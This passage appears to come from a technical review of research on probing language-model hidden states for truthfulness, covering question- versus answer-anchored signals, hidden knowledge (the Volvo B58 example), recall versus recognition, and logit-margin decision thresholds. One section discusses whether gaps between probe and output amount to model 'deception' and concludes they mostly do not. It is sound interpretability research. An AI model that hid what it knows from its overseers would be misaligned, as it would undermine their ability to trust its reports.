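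Luo and colleagues began by measuring how much the probe's loss depended on attention from the answer back to the key words of the question. The measure multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The results formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They therefore proposed a question-anchored pathway, where the evidence about truth comes from information that flows from the question to the answer tokens, and an answer-anchored pathway, where it comes from the answer itself.

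To test this, Luo and colleagues used attention knockout, blocking attention to key words such as "South Carolina" in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's prediction flipped, they classed the answer as question-anchored, and otherwise as answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities changed a lot in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. The paper's plots of these shifts have scales that mostly run to 60 or 80 percentage points, compared with 10 to 30 points for a control that blocked attention to random question words.

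Part of that contrast is automatic, because a verdict can't flip unless the probability moves. Token patching is a better test because it applies a different change to the same groups. Luo and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced their key words with those from another question, but kept the answer, producing pairs such as "What is the capital of Connecticut? It is Columbia." The answer is now false, and because the model didn't generate it for this question, it is in effect a supplied answer. The probe's verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones, and replacing random words had a much smaller effect.

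In another test, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's verdicts on answer-anchored answers barely changed, so those verdicts can't have depended on whether Columbia is the capital of the state in the question. They may have depended on the wording or on how plausible the answer sounds.

Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to involve better-known people, places and things. They interpret this to mean that a model compares the answer with the question when it has the relevant knowledge, and otherwise relies on patterns in the answer. But the way they sorted the answers could produce the accuracy difference even if there is only one pathway. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe towards "false", most of the verdicts that flip will have started as "true", and those answers are more likely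 to be correct. The popularity difference could arise in the same way, because models are more often right about well-known subjects. The 2025 paper *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* takes a related but more sceptical view, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

Another probe predicted from the unaltered hidden states which group an answer belonged to, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.93 on three models. This shows only that the groups differ in some way a classifier can detect, although Luo and colleagues call it self-awareness. The distinction is still useful in practice. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.89, depending on the questions. Training a separate probe for each group and weighting their outputs by the likely pathway raised this to 0.75 to 0.92, while combining two ordinary probes gave almost no improvement.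 Adjusting the attention between answer and question gave a larger improvement, to 0.79 to 0.94.

### Recognition and recall

A model has to recall an answer from the question alone to generate it, but only has to recognise a supplied answer to judge it. Suppose the training text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may have learned a strong link from "Oasis" to "Boardwalk" but only a weak one back. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it has to use the weak link. If someone supplies "Oasis", the model can use the strong link and check whether it leads to the club in the question.

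*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested recall and recognition from behaviour alone, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model, given the original passage up to that point, could usually supply the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. It counted as known if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known.

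The comparison between question formats doesn't have that problem. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. But when the questions came with four options, the reverse ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The models could often pick out an answer they couldn't produce, much as people can recognise a name they couldn't remember. Still, a correct choice may only mean that the model ruled out the other options.

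The pattern was similar for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. When models built for reasoning thought before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Many wrong answers therefore probably come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

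The toy model suggests how recognizing an answer could produce a probe reading. Its truth signal depends on links from answers back to subjects, which can act only once an answer is in the text. A supplied answer would likewise activate its own stored associations in a language model, which could explain a high reading on a correct answer that the model rarely or never generates.

For large models, that last step is still an inference. Calderon and colleagues recorded no activations, and Luo and colleagues showed that some readings depend on the question but did not show which stored associations the model used. A direct test would supply a model with correct answers to reverse questions it gets wrong, then disable the link from answer to subject and check whether the probe's score falls.

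## Can a reading reveal a correct answer the model almost never produces?

It sometimes can. *Inside-Out*, the 2025 paper by Gekhman and colleagues with the Volvo B58 example, reports the most thorough test so far. For about 7% of the questions, a model failed to write a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe on its hidden states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once researchers supplied it. Earlier studies had also found probes and outputs disagreeing, but mostly about answers the model could easily have given.

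### Early disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, questions with two possible answers, such as "Is Sting a police officer?" They took one verdict from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers and another from a linear probe on the hidden state after each answer. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe was right 62.5% of the time and the output 61.8% on general yes-no questions, 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on short factual claims.

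Earlier papers had compared such gaps to lying. To test that comparison, Liu, Casper and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output were. They used "deception" only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, without implying that the model intended anything. Such cases were common only on the factual claims, where the output did little better than chance and they thought a better prompt would probably change the results. In most other disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure.

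On the yes-no and science questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, so the output contained information the probe didn't capture. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they scored at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Liu, Casper and colleagues concluded that most mismatches came from "different prediction pathways" rather than a latent intent to produce false output.

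Orgad and colleagues studied answers that the models had generated freely. Their probes did best on the exact answer tokens, but so did some scores based only on the output. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on trivia questions, the lowest output score across all tokens in the reply had an AUC of 0.63. Using only the exact answer tokens raised the AUC to 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the probe. This change closed more than half of the apparent gap between the output score and the probe.

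They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on trivia, maths and a test of gender bias. The largest gains, of 30 to 40 points in some cases, were on questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, and on questions where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. The probe added almost nothing on questions the model usually got right. Part of this contrast follows from how they grouped the questions, because picking the model's most common answer is bound to fail when the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. A probe that chooses among samples can only find correct answers that the model has already produced.

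### Defining knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues wanted to compare what a model's hidden states and its outputs reveal about the same fact. They start with a set of plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and a score S for each. The score can be internal, computed from hidden states, or external, computed only from output probabilities. For a question q,

K_q = (number of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer has the higher S) / (number of correct-wrong pairs)

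K is the average of K_q over different phrasings of the question. K* is 1 if K is exactly 1, meaning every correct answer outscores every wrong one for every phrasing, and 0 otherwise. K_q is almost the same as the within-question AUROC, but a tie counts as a loss instead of half a win. The full definition also sets K_q to zero if any junk string, such as "#%", outscores a plausible answer, though the researchers expected every reasonable score to pass that check.

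A model has hidden knowledge of some kind of fact if there is an internal score T such that

average K using T > average K using S + Δ, for every external score S

where Δ is a margin, which they set with a test of statistical significance. The two sides of this definition have different burdens. A single internal score is enough to establish hidden knowledge, but every external score has to fall short.

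A score with a higher K can be worse at picking a single answer. Suppose a question has two correct and three wrong candidates, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A score that ranks one correct answer first and the other last orders three of these pairs correctly. If another score ranks a wrong answer first and the two correct ones next, it orders four pairs correctly, but its top answer is wrong.

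### The experiment

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions made from entries in the Wikidata database. Gekhman and colleagues used its questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They removed duplicates, questions that contained their own answer and questions with more than one listed answer. That left about 1,700 test questions for each of three models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in versions trained to follow instructions.

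Each model answered each question 1,000 times at temperature 1. In 64% of cases, the samples didn't include the answer listed in the database, so the researchers added it. The share of questions with no correct sample was lower, at 56%, because a sample can be correct but worded differently from the database's answer, as "Volvo" is for "Volvo Buses".

They compared the probe with three external scores:

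- The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This determines how often the answer turns up in samples.
- The same probability adjusted for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. Otherwise, long answers get low scores just for being long.
- P(True), the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked about it. In this version, the prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and the model has to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when only those two letters count.

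They also tried asking the models to write down a numerical score, but this worked poorly, so they dropped it.

The internal score was the probability from a logistic probe trained on 2,000 questions, 500 of each kind. A trained probe could learn facts from its training answers and use them in the test, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. To prevent this, the researchers kept the people and things in the training questions and answers out of the test. For example, someone whose marriage came up in training could not be the right answer to a test question about someone else's marriage. In the check described earlier, classifiers given only the words performed at chance, which suggests that this worked.

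### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" had six candidate answers, two correct and four wrong, which makes eight pairs. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
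| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs won | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

"Volvo" has a higher plain probability than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but a lower one than "BMW". "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all, so it ranks lower in all four of its pairs, and K is 3/8.

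Adjusting for length lowers K slightly, to 2/8. The numbers fit taking a square root for "Volvo" (the root of 0.012 is 0.110) and a cube root for "BMW Group", which has one more token. This raises the longer answer's score more, putting it just ahead at 0.114. "Volvo" now scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and "Volvo Buses" still scores lower in every pair.

With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which doesn't count as a win. "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but slightly lower than "BMW" and "BMW Group". Together, they win five of the eight comparisons. The model would almost never write "Volvo Buses", but when asked about it, gives it as high a score as any other candidate.

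The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1. "BMW", which the model would write about three times out of four, scores only 0.024. But one of the eight comparisons is close, with "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. Every score is below 0.5, so with the usual cutoff the probe would classify even "Volvo Buses", its top-ranked answer, as wrong.

### How large the gap is

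The researchers picked the Volvo question to illustrate the effect, so the averages matter more. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K and K* than any external score, and every difference was statistically significant.

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or about 40% overall. These differences are relative, so a gap of 50% could mean 0.60 against 0.40 or 0.30 against 0.20. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. This is close to the gap for Llama, which has a quarter as many parameters, so differences between model families may matter more than size in this range.

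P(True) was the best external score in every combination, and its strong results on Llama explain why the gap is small for that model. Much of what sampling misses can therefore be recovered without access to the model's internals, by giving the model the right answer and asking whether it is correct. Only the knowledge that this method also misses counts as hidden.

### Answers that 1,000 samples missed

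If none of the sampled answers to a question was correct, K* was 0 by definition until the researchers added the correct answer. Adding it raised the probe's average K* in all 12 combinations. It never raised the average K* for plain probability, and lowered it in seven. The result for plain probability is expected, because an answer too improbable to appear in 1,000 samples is unlikely to be more probable than every answer that did.

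Adding the correct answers raised the accuracy of the probe's top choice by 8.3 percentage points. So on at least 8% of the questions, the probe's top choice was a correct answer that the model had never sampled. Gekhman and colleagues also used a stricter definition, counting only questions where no sample was correct in any wording, the added answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1. On average, these made up 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong.

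The 1% limit is loose, because an answer with a probability of 1% would almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples. Even an answer with a probability of 0.3% would be absent from all 1,000 only about 5% of the time. So "almost never" here mostly means less than about one time in 300, and for some answers far less.

A single wrong label can change K* from 0 to 1. But mistakes by the language model that judged the answers probably didn't inflate the stricter count much. In a check against human labels, the judge hardly ever rejected a correct answer. It sometimes accepted a wrong one, and about 9% of the answers it accepted for manufacturers were wrong, but that kind of mistake removes a question from the count by making it look as if it has a correct sample.

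### Choosing answers with the probe

If a probe can rank answers, it might also help a model answer questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by taking the top-scoring answer from the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable token at each step) | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
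| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's top choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's top choice, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding, which the researchers describe as a 12% relative improvement. But choosing the most probable sample gained 1.1 points, because picking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the best of the external scores, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required hidden states.

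With the correct answer added, accuracy rose to 32.0%. This can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much the lack of good candidates had limited the probe. The probe also made many errors of its own, since every question now had at least one correct candidate and a perfect selector would have scored 100%. Even when the model had sampled a correct answer itself, the probe chose one only a little over half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some correct samples were guesses, which a model could make without having learned the fact.

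Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe here. These results are compatible because a relative gap can be large when the external scores are poor, and a good average over pairs is easier to achieve than scoring a correct answer above every wrong one.

### Phrasing, training and the choice of scores

The definition of K averages over several phrasings, but the experiment used only one per question to save computation. Some of those phrasings were awkward, including the one about the Volvo, and a more natural question might have produced the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between questions that closely followed the source text and more natural versions, in 104 comparisons across 13 models. Phrasing is therefore less likely to explain the average gap, but it could still affect individual questions, since a new wording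 could help with some and hurt with others. They also suggest that seemingly hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can recall in some contexts and not in others, so that the right prompt would bring them out.

The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 questions with labeled answers, while the external scores came from the model without further training. The probe couldn't learn the answers to the test questions from these labels, but it could learn which features of the hidden states to use, and similar training might improve the model's outputs too. Liu, Casper and colleagues tried something like this with GPT2-XL. After further training on correct answers, the model's outputs were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims. On the yes-no questions, the probe was still more accurate, by 1.7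 points.

Finally, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, but the researchers tested only three. They call their result a lower bound because a better internal score might exist, but a better external score would shrink the gap. Such an external score may already exist for yes-no judgments. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that the difference between a model's raw scores for YES and NO ranked statements well even when the model always said yes.

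One can also add up the probabilities of different ways to write the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) did this for the first token. In one example, the tokens that could begin the correct answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, included "Saint", "St" and "C" and had a total probability of 0.50. The model instead produced "Mos", at 0.31, because no single correct token was as likely. Across nine instruction-trained models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the tokens that could begin the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers.

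Those percentages overstate how often the model came close to the right answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a first token that matched the right answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model favoured Smith. Cases like the cathedral made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers. Adding up probabilities would not help with the Volvo question either, because the two correct answers have a combined probability of about 0.012.

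As one explanation of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues speculated that training after pretraining concentrates probability on a single answer, leaving other plausible answers with very little. Yeom and colleagues' results offer some support for this. In cases like the cathedral, the average probability of the wrong token the model chose rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In versions without that training, it stayed at about 0.30 regardless of size.

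### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had never stored a fact or had stored it but failed to recall it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor otherwise known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that were stored but not recalled grew to as much as 40% when the models answered without reasoning. Both kinds of failure are therefore likely to be common in models of the size that researchers usually probe.

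Some evidence also suggests that a model's hidden states reflect whether it will itself recall an answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's states often did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the models differed, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better, but on maths they did no better. Since these probes read only the question, they can't identify the right answer.

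Whether a model can produce a correct answer also depends on whether it is allowed to reason first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on the same four kinds of question and on a harder set, SimpleQA-Verified. They sampled up to 100 answers per question with reasoning off, then again with it on. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B on the harder set, the share nearly doubled. Few of these questions needed several steps, so reasoning probably helped by improving recall.

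Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on the four kinds of question was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. A single copy of the phrase helped less. Related facts helped too. The model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given the facts about the other kings from its own reasoning, with the answer removed. That example also has a simpler explanation, because a list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* includes no probe readings, so it can't show whether reasoning recovers the answers that a probe ranks first.

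In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) prefilled only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

A first token gives away part of the answer. A person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each one both its own correct first token and its partner's. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely choices, and compared tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability. If the correct token helped only by narrowing the options, the model should have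 been equally confident after either one. All four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is modest, but it is evidence that the models had stored something about the answer.

The signal was too weak to find the correct answer unaided. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident in. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, but the search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that keeps several likely continuations at once. The correct start usually scored higher than most of the alternatives but lower than the one the model already preferred. Similarly, "Volvo Buses" would have to score higher than "BMW", not just higher than some other company, to be chosen.

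## How much of the gap is only a misplaced decision threshold?

A probe can beat a model's own verdicts even when the model's output contains almost everything the probe detects. A model judging a supplied answer needs a score for the answer and a cutoff above which it says yes, and a bad cutoff produces bad verdicts even when the scores are good. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, from the criterion, which is where the cutoff lies. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that a model with low sensitivity needs better training, while one with a bad criterion only needs recalibration.

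### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli describe an extreme case of a bad cutoff in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked it whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. They used 30 logical arguments, each written on 20 topics, which made 600 texts. Each text appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, which in most cases reversed the claim and in some swapped two things in the sentence.

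The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 arguments, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each argument, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising an argument from its training.

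They then looked for the verdict in the model's raw output scores, or logits. The logit margin is

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

where z is the logit of each word. If the model has to choose between the two words at temperature 0, it says YES whenever m is above zero. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. Most of what the probe detected had therefore reached the output, and disappeared only when the margin became a word.

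Suppose the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one. The valid conclusion correctly gets the higher margin, but both margins are positive, so the model says YES to both. In Qwen3-0.6B every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a bell curve, only about one in 500,000 would fall below zero.

Changing the decision threshold corrects much of this. Villuri and colleagues compared the margin with a cutoff τ instead of zero, again choosing τ on 29 arguments and testing it on the thirtieth. The cutoff was about 2.93. Since the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, this means accepting a conclusion only if the model gives YES at least 19 times the probability of NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The median margin worked equally well as a cutoff and needed no labeled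 examples, but only because the researchers knew that half the conclusions were valid.

The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the new cutoff closes 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. The rest comes from the probe's better ranking.

### What moves the threshold

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples also changed the order of the margins (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.79). But they hardly improved the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, since the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, which no cutoff on the original margins could match, so reasoning probably added computation.

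The researchers also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five small models. Across the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because every conclusion gets the same verdict when the cutoff is far outside the range of the margins. But the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so rewording the prompt changed where the margins lay more than how well they ranked the conclusions. Because the margins shifted, a cutoff fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on another.

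Qwen3-0.6B seems biased towards the word YES rather than too ready to accept conclusions. Negating the question swapped the correct answers, but the model still mostly answered YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%. The version without instruction training also answered YES to nearly everything, so the bias didn't come from training to please users.

Changing the temperature moves a cutoff less cleanly. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, sensitivity changed along with the cutoff, partly because the models wrote different answers. Supplied answers avoid this complication because their text stays fixed.

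Misplaced cutoffs also occur in much larger models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose cutoff they could locate well, 18 answered yes too rarely, the opposite of Qwen3-0.6B's problem. Reversed questions, such as whether using the tool was a mistake, showed that a preference for the word "No" explained nearly all of this bias in four of 16 models. In the other twelve, the bias remained after accounting for that preference. Sensitivity rose with size within a model family, but size didn't determine the cutoff. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had cutoffs on opposite sides of the correct one.

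### What the probe adds in larger models

On the logic task, the larger Qwen models had no such trouble with the cutoff, and the probe had little left to add.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
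| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, a problem unrelated to the decision threshold. A researcher who compared only the free replies with the probe would see a gap of about ten points and might mistake the model's failure to follow the format for hidden knowledge.

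The remaining lead of 0.008 to 0.010 is close to the smallest difference the experiment can detect, but it can still matter for individual cases. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and a probe trained on other arguments classified 63.4% of those correctly. Overall, the probe was 95.0% accurate and the model was 93.2% accurate.

### Three reasons for an uninformative answer

If a model's answers say nothing about which conclusions are valid, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases.

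| Case | Margin | Probe | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict computed but wrongly thresholded | High AUC | High AUC | A new cutoff or better prompt |
| Verdict computed but missed by the output | Near 0.5 | High AUC | Access to the hidden states |
| Verdict not computed | Low AUC | Low AUC | None of these |

For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, the gap comes mainly from a misplaced decision threshold, and a small part comes from information that the output misses. The researchers built a maze task to check that the method could also give a negative result. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left", and the supplied answer gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the answer alone gives no clue to whether it is correct. As expected, a probe without the path got an AUC of 0.500, which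 is chance level.

The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no verdict to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a lead of 0.118, which is larger than any on the logic task. The output can therefore fail to reflect a substantial part of a verdict, at least when a small model has only partly computed it.

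A low probe AUC can't prove that the model computed nothing, because the information might be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a probe that was up to 89% accurate on solutions the model judged correctly fell below 50% on supplied solutions with a right final answer but invalid reasoning. Even a probe trained with such solutions included struggled to classify them. The model seems never to have computed a verdict on these solutions, but the evidence comes only from linear probes.

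The three cases also leave out an output that ranks answers backwards. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) argues that moving a threshold cannot produce a backwards ranking, and reports such a ranking in Apertus 1.5 8B before instruction training, on negated statements about geography such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's log-odds of "True" over "False" had a sensitivity corresponding to an AUC of about 0.27, so no single cutoff would make its verdicts reliable. A probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated ones backwards, which suggests that the model's answers depended on whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers also separated true from false statements perfectly.

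Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal when they asked for answers as arbitrary letters, with "B" meaning that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The output reflected the verdict but paired it with the wrong letter, and moving the cutoff didn't help.

Common sense can also interfere with a model's answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used causal questions whose correct answers contradict common sense. A probe recovered the correct answer about 97% of the time, while the models' yes-no answers shifted towards the commonsense ones and were right only about half the time. If the effect of common sense varies from question to question, a single decision threshold can't correct for it.

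### Validity or plausibility

A valid conclusion may sound more plausible than an invalid one, so a probe could succeed without the premises. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input in one version and replaced them with premises from a different text in another. The probe's AUC was 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with the wrong ones, compared with 0.962 with the right ones. Much of what the probe detected was therefore in the conclusion.

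How much the premises mattered depended on the edit. For negated conclusions, the probe reached an AUC of 0.933 without premises, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds odd. When the edit swapped who did what but kept the same words, the AUC was only 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises. The controls were for probes, so they don't show how much of the margin's 0.887 also came from plausibility.

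Plausibility and validity seem hard to separate inside larger models too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from arguments the model judged invalid to those it judged valid was roughly parallel to the direction from statements it judged false to those it judged true. A probe trained to detect either validity or plausibility would probably respond to the other too.

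Clues in the text were an even bigger problem when Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the reply, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on the hidden states reached only 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone could spot from the text alone. Labeling answers by keywords added to the problem because the labels then depended partly on the surface of the text.

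### Why a threshold can't explain a ranking

The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported concerns the order of candidate answers to the same question. Adding a constant offset b to every margin can't change that order, because m₁ + b is greater than m₂ + b exactly when m₁ is greater than m₂. An offset that differs between questions can't change it either, as long as it is the same for every answer to one question.

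On the Volvo B58 question, for example, Gemma-2-9B's P(True) was 0.926 for the correct answer, "Volvo", and 0.941 for the wrong answer, "BMW". These correspond to margins of about 2.5 and 2.8, so any cutoff low enough to accept "Volvo" also accepts "BMW". A misplaced threshold can explain why the model accepts both answers, but not why it scores the wrong one higher.

P(True) was itself a logit margin in all but name, because it uses only the logits of "A" (correct) and "B" (incorrect):

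P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = z(A) − z(B)

This rises whenever m rises, so the two rank answers identically. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared a probe with a margin, and the probe still had a higher average K, by 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On the logic task, the probe's AUC was about 9% higher than the margin's at 0.6B and 1% higher at 4B and 8B. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because K and AUC are calculated differently, but the difference between the two sets of results is large enough to need an explanation.

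This may be partly because the logic task became too easy. The margin already had an AUC of 0.98, so the probe could barely improve on it, and the probe's lead was larger where the task was harder for the model, as in the short mazes. The prompt also contained all the evidence needed to check a conclusion. To judge who made a bus, by contrast, a model must retrieve something it learned in training, and the result may not fully reach the output.

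But factual questions don't always produce a large gap. Laubrock also tested simple statements of fact with six instruction-trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. When the results are converted to AUCs, the probes score between 0.88 and 0.95 and the models' log-odds between 0.83 and 0.92. The probe scored higher for every model, but only by about 0.02 to 0.06.

The choice of candidates in the hidden-knowledge experiment may explain some of the remaining gap. The model had generated most of the wrong answers, so the experiment selected for mistakes that the output favours. If P(True) tends to favour the same mistakes, this selection would hurt P(True) more than the probe. Using the letters "A" and "B" may also have weakened P(True), since arbitrary letters worked so badly on the logic task. P(True) still ranked answers better than the other external scores, so its ranking can't have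 been reversed in general, but YES or NO might have worked better than the letters.

Training on labeled examples may also explain part of the probe's lead. After fine-tuning, the models of Liu, Casper and colleagues often outperformed the probe, even when the fine-tuning used a consistency objective instead of labels. The fine-tuning may only have trained the models to use information they already contained.

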